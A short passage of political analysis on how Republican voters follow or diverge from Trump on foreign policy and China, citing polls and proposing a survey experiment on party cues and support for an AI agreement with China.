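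Republican voters do not always adopt Trump's positions. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The American Political Environment Is Ripe for a New Foreign Policy Vision* argues that he has moved them to the right on immigration but failed to persuade most of them to support other central parts of his foreign policy. They can also view China more warmly in general and still be suspicious of it on particular issues. In the week after Trump's visit to Beijing, Napolitan News Service's *Just Half Now Call China an Enemy of Democracy* (2026) found that 83 percent of Republicans considered Chinese purchases of American farmland a serious threat to national security.

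None of these repeated questions mentions AI. A pollster could test how party loyalty affects views on AI by telling a random half of Republican respondents that Trump supports a particular AI agreement with China, then asking all of them whether they support it. The result would probably depend on the agreement, because Republicans who take their lead from Trump would currently support the incident channel and oppose limits on superintelligence.
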